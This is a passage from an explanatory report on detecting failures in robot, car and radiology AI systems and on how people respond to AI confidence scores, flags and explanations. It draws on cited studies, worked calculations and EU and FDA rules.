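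A car may have less than a second to detect a failure. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the system has 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds, to detect the problem and start braking. Huang and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds for one confidence estimate based on reworded instructions. The car would travel 21 metres in that time, although running the reworded versions in parallel could reduce the delay. Averaging over time also causes delay. VLA-FAIL's plan comparison score keeps 90% of its previous value at each update. With a new plan every 0.14 seconds, the score would update about six times in 0.83 seconds and move only 47% of the way to its new level.

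False alarms are also harder to tolerate in a car. A car that checks for failure ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per 100,000 checks would cause an unnecessary fallback about every three hours. Drives also have no fixed length, so a limit calibrated for tasks of a few hundred steps has no obvious equivalent for driving.

A robot arm can often just freeze, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A driver would have less than a second to take over, which is hardly realistic. The fallback would therefore have to be a separate automatic system that can brake or steer to the roadside, and its failures would matter as much as the detector's.

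### What the evidence favours

For robot arms, separate detectors have the best support. SAFE ranked attempts better than token probabilities did in every comparison, including on real hardware, and it leaves the robot's movements unchanged. Rescaling can turn a good detector's score into a probability, but it can't replace the detector. The guarantees are of limited use here, since SAFE's covers only false alarms and often failed on new tasks. Sceptics can point to the real arm, the best available test of unfamiliar work, where SAFE's score fell from 0.868 to 0.642.

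A convincing trial would use physical robots on tasks absent from the detector's training data, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Researchers would randomly assign each attempt to one of three conditions: the detector runs silently, its alarms trigger a stop or handover, or the same number of handovers come at random times. The silent attempts would show the detection delay and false alarms, and comparing the other two conditions would show whether the detector's timing prevents more failures than random help. If the difference were as large as in Huang and colleagues' simulation, 94.7% against 89.7%, each of the two handover conditions would need about 450 attempts for a good chance of detecting it.

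An equivalent test for cars would start on a closed track with staged hazards, such as a covered camera or an unfamiliar obstacle. The main result should be how often the car reaches a safe state before the hazard, along with the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate on public roads by recording the detector's alarms without letting the untested detector control the brakes.

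## Do people decide better when they see confidence or flagged cases?

Deferral makes a hospital safer only if the person who receives the case, or sees a confidence score, responds well. A car's automatic fallback can brake as soon as an alarm sounds, but a doctor can ignore a warning. RadLE 2.0 rates models on how well they hand over doubtful cases, but a good handover doesn't help if the radiologist then approves the wrong answer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies test algorithms in isolation rather than with the radiologists who use them.

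Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call these misuse and disuse. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because no alarm went off.

### Most flags are false alarms

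Suppose a VLM produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. A detector flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All outputs | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags, or 15.5%, mark a real error. Someone who knows that the detector catches 90% of errors may expect most flags to be right. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare errors were to begin with. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is wrong, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the wrong outputs and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the share of flags that are real is

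$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same detector, 69% of the flags would be real errors if the model's error rate were 20%, but fewer than 2% would be if it were 0.2%. So if a vendor improves the model but not the detector, reviewers will see a larger share of false alarms.

The flags still save a lot of work. At three minutes per review, checking 1,160 outputs takes 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. But the benefit depends on what the reviewer does with them. If she corrects a share $q$ of the flagged errors and wrongly changes a share $b$ of the flagged correct outputs, the number of errors left is

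$$20 + 180(1-q) + 980b$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, this comes to 87 errors, 49 of which the reviewer introduced. If $b$ rose above 16.5%, the review would introduce more errors than it corrected. A reviewer who has learned that more than five in six flags are false alarms may also start to approve flagged cases too quickly. If she corrected only half of the flagged errors, 90 would get through.

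### What an unflagged case tells the reviewer

In many hospitals, a radiologist will still look at every case, flagged or not. Only 1 in 442 of the 8,840 unflagged outputs is wrong, compared with 1 in 50 overall, so it is reasonable to look at unflagged cases less closely. The danger is that the radiologist will check them even less carefully than the detector's accuracy justifies.

A radiologist who reads every case without flags might catch 60% of the 200 errors and miss 80. With flags, she might catch 95% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the rest, because she skims unflagged cases.

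| | Errors flagged | Errors left after her review |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 80 |
| Detector catches 90% of errors | 180 | 27 |
| Detector catches 50% of errors | 100 | 95 |

The weaker detector leaves more errors than having no detector at all, even though each of its correct flags is useful. A change of scanner could easily move a detector from the second row to the third, since the trained detectors for contrastive models lost nearly all their advantage on new data. The radiologist could not notice this from the flags alone. A department could protect itself by mixing some unflagged cases into the review queue without marking them. This would keep reviewers from assuming that an unflagged case is fine, and the errors they found in those cases would show how many the detector was missing.

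### Five ways to describe an AI's performance

A system can show its user how reliable it is instead of flagging cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of showing reliability with 272 people recruited online. Participants looked at a table of facts about a person, such as education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

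One group of participants worked without the AI, and another saw only its prediction. A third group also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The last group saw the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy on people similar to the one being judged. To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes/no splits, to predict where the AI made mistakes. The tree sorted the people being judged into subgroups. It worked as a simple error detector, but participants saw how often the AI had been right in the relevant subgroup instead of a warning.

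For four of the AI's eight wrong predictions, the researchers made sure that the confidence and the similar-case accuracy were appropriately low. For the other four, both were misleadingly high. The last two columns show the odds of following wrong advice, adjusted for age and practice score, relative to people who saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds, signal misleadingly high | Odds, signal low |
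|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference to the score, which makes sense because a single figure for all predictions can't help anyone decide which ones to reject. Showing confidence or similar-case accuracy helped people reject wrong predictions when the value shown was low, but made them more likely to follow wrong predictions when it was high. How much either measure helped therefore depended on how well its values separated right predictions from wrong ones.

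*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same experiment to argue that medical AI should show doctors its record on similar cases. According to the abstract, this information was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results don't support that. People who saw the similar-case figures followed the AI's overconfident errors more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed these errors less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The abstract doesn't mention that the group shown confidence had the highest score.

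The improvements are small and uncertain. Always following the AI would have given 80% correct answers, and the confidence group beat that by one answer in 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so they randomly assigned participants only among the four groups with AI. Among those, the confidence group led the prediction-only group by 3.5 points, about twice the standard error by a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores. The group shown similar cases led by 2.5 points, about one and a half times the standard error. Participants did not have to be experts, and the study involved no images.

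Tasks with images provide some support for the similar-case idea. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, using fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could significantly improve the accuracy of people working with the AI. A hospital could do something similar without a confidence score, for example by telling radiologists that its model often misses atelectasis.

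### When confidence points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested misleading confidence more directly. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle on their own. They then saw a simulated AI's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

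The researchers called the confidence calibrated when it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice (8 puzzles) and miscalibrated when it was the other way round (7 puzzles). The remaining five had medium confidence. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones. The reported odds can be converted into the share of people who ended up with a wrong answer:

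| Participant's first answer | AI's advice | Wrong at the end, calibrated confidence | Wrong at the end, miscalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 12% | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | 35% | 86% |

The second row shows that when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, six out of seven people who had started with a wrong answer failed to correct it. A model that understates its confidence can therefore leave most users' mistakes uncorrected even when its answers are right, so a developer who trains a model to express more doubt has to watch for underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

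Fregosi and colleagues use "calibration" to mean something closer to discrimination, because they judge each answer separately by whether the confidence was high when the AI was right. If a perfectly calibrated system is right in 80% of its high-confidence answers, the other 20% would still count as miscalibrated here. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people benefit from scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from Platt scaling, which leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. The puzzles also came in a fixed order and differed between the conditions, so some of the effect may come from the puzzles.

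### Radiologists and persuasive explanations

Song and colleagues published a study of ten readers of chest images in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, each reader diagnosed 100 cases from a Korean teaching collection by choosing from a list of options, then later diagnosed them again with help from one of two randomly assigned models. The help included a suggested diagnosis and a written rationale.

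GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images. GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the clinical details and the images themselves, so only GPT-4o was used as a VLM. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the higher accuracy to the expert descriptions, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

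The results are odds ratios. A value above 1 means the outcome became more likely as the factor increased, and a value below 1 means it became less likely.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Adequate interaction with the model | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Adequate interaction with the model | 2.06 |
| Better rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
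| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

If readers normally accepted 40% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 0.54 would lower this to about 26%, and one of 1.71 would raise it to about 53%. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a synovial sarcoma in a woman with a chest wall mass. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, an excellent rationale for a fungal infection led three readers to correct their own mistakes.

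The figure for model confidence is the largest, but it is harder to interpret. "Adequate interaction" presumably means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. If the model was usually right when it was confident, readers who simply accepted its confident suggestions would do well on this measure. The study didn't vary confidence at random, so the association doesn't establish that showing a confidence score improved decisions or led readers to accept fewer wrong suggestions. The association was also weaker among experts. The study had ten readers and used teaching cases, which are usually harder than routine ones, so it can't establish how strong these effects are in practice.

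In other experiments too, explanations persuaded people whether or not the advice was right. In a study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On those figures, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 52% of the time. A hospital's average accuracy could therefore improve while its doctors became worse at catching the model's errors. Digital Health Insights reports that wrong AI advice cut lay people's accuracy by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% without one.

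*AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) tested 220 physicians. Each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated assistant, according to RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% if the assistant highlighted the relevant part of the image and 85.3% if it gave a more general explanation, DOTmed reports. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with highlighting and 26.1% with the general explanation. These figures don't include physicians working without advice, so they can't show how many errors the assistant caused. But if a gate passes a wrong answer to a physician with a convincing explanation, the physician may not correct it.

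A list of possible answers could also mislead a reviewer. If a list produced by conformal prediction leaves out the right diagnosis, a radiologist may not consider it, even if they would have thought of it without the list.

### Letting the score choose the reader

If doctors respond unpredictably to a score, a hospital can hide it from them and use it only to decide who reads the case. The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, which researchers at Google published in 2023. It learns from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis in past cases. It finds the scores at which the AI tends to be right more often than clinicians, and leaves the remaining cases to clinicians. It doesn't need access to the images or the AI's internals.

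The principle is a small extension of Chow's rule. Let $a(c)$ be the share of cases with score $c$ that the AI gets right, and $h(c)$ the share that clinicians get right. If an error costs $L$ and a review costs $R$, accepting the AI's answer is cheaper when

$$a(c) > h(c) - \frac{R}{L}$$

Suppose that clinicians get 95% of the cases at a given score right and that one error counts as much as 50 reviews. The AI's answer should then be accepted without review if the AI is right in more than 93% of those cases. At another score, where the images are harder, clinicians might get only 80% right, and the threshold for the AI would fall to 78%. A rule based on the AI's confidence alone would not account for this difference in clinicians' accuracy.

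On past UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and it cut clinicians' workload by about two thirds. But these results were calculated from past decisions, which clinicians had made while reading a normal mix of cases. Under CoDoC, they would receive mostly difficult cases and would know that the AI had passed them on. Their accuracy, $h(c)$, could rise because they took more care or fall because the work became more tiring.

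Later breast-screening research comes close to testing this. In 2025, Dutch researchers used about 41,000 past screening examinations to simulate a system in which the AI decided alone when it was certain and left the other cases to two radiologists. In the simulation, radiologists' workload fell by up to 38%, with nearly the same number of cancers found and women recalled. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest AI risk scores. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers than with standard double reading.

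MASAI is strong evidence that software can safely distribute work among radiologists in screening, but it sorted cases by cancer risk, not uncertainty. The two can differ, since a model can predict cancer with little uncertainty, or give a fairly low risk score that is very uncertain. Neither project used a VLM, and breast screening involves one narrow question about a standard type of image. To test deferral for a VLM, a hospital could randomly assign patients to normal reading, deferral by the model's uncertainty, or deferral of the same number of cases at random, then compare errors in the final reports.

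### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. None of these articles requires a confidence score for each output, or requires any such score to be calibrated.

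These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to cars, and the EU has to work similar requirements into its vehicle rules.

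The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that analyses medical images as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant patient groups and explain to users what the output means and what the device's limitations are. In principles issued in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators advised developers to focus on how well people and AI perform together. Both documents are recommendations, and neither creates a general duty to provide calibrated confidence.

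A manufacturer could meet the accuracy-disclosure rules mainly with average figures in a manual. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who knew the AI's overall accuracy did only 0.6 points better than people who saw only its predictions. The EU's requirement to report performance for particular groups, where it applies, is closer to the information about similar cases that seemed to help, but a doctor would still have to remember those figures when reading a relevant patient's scan.
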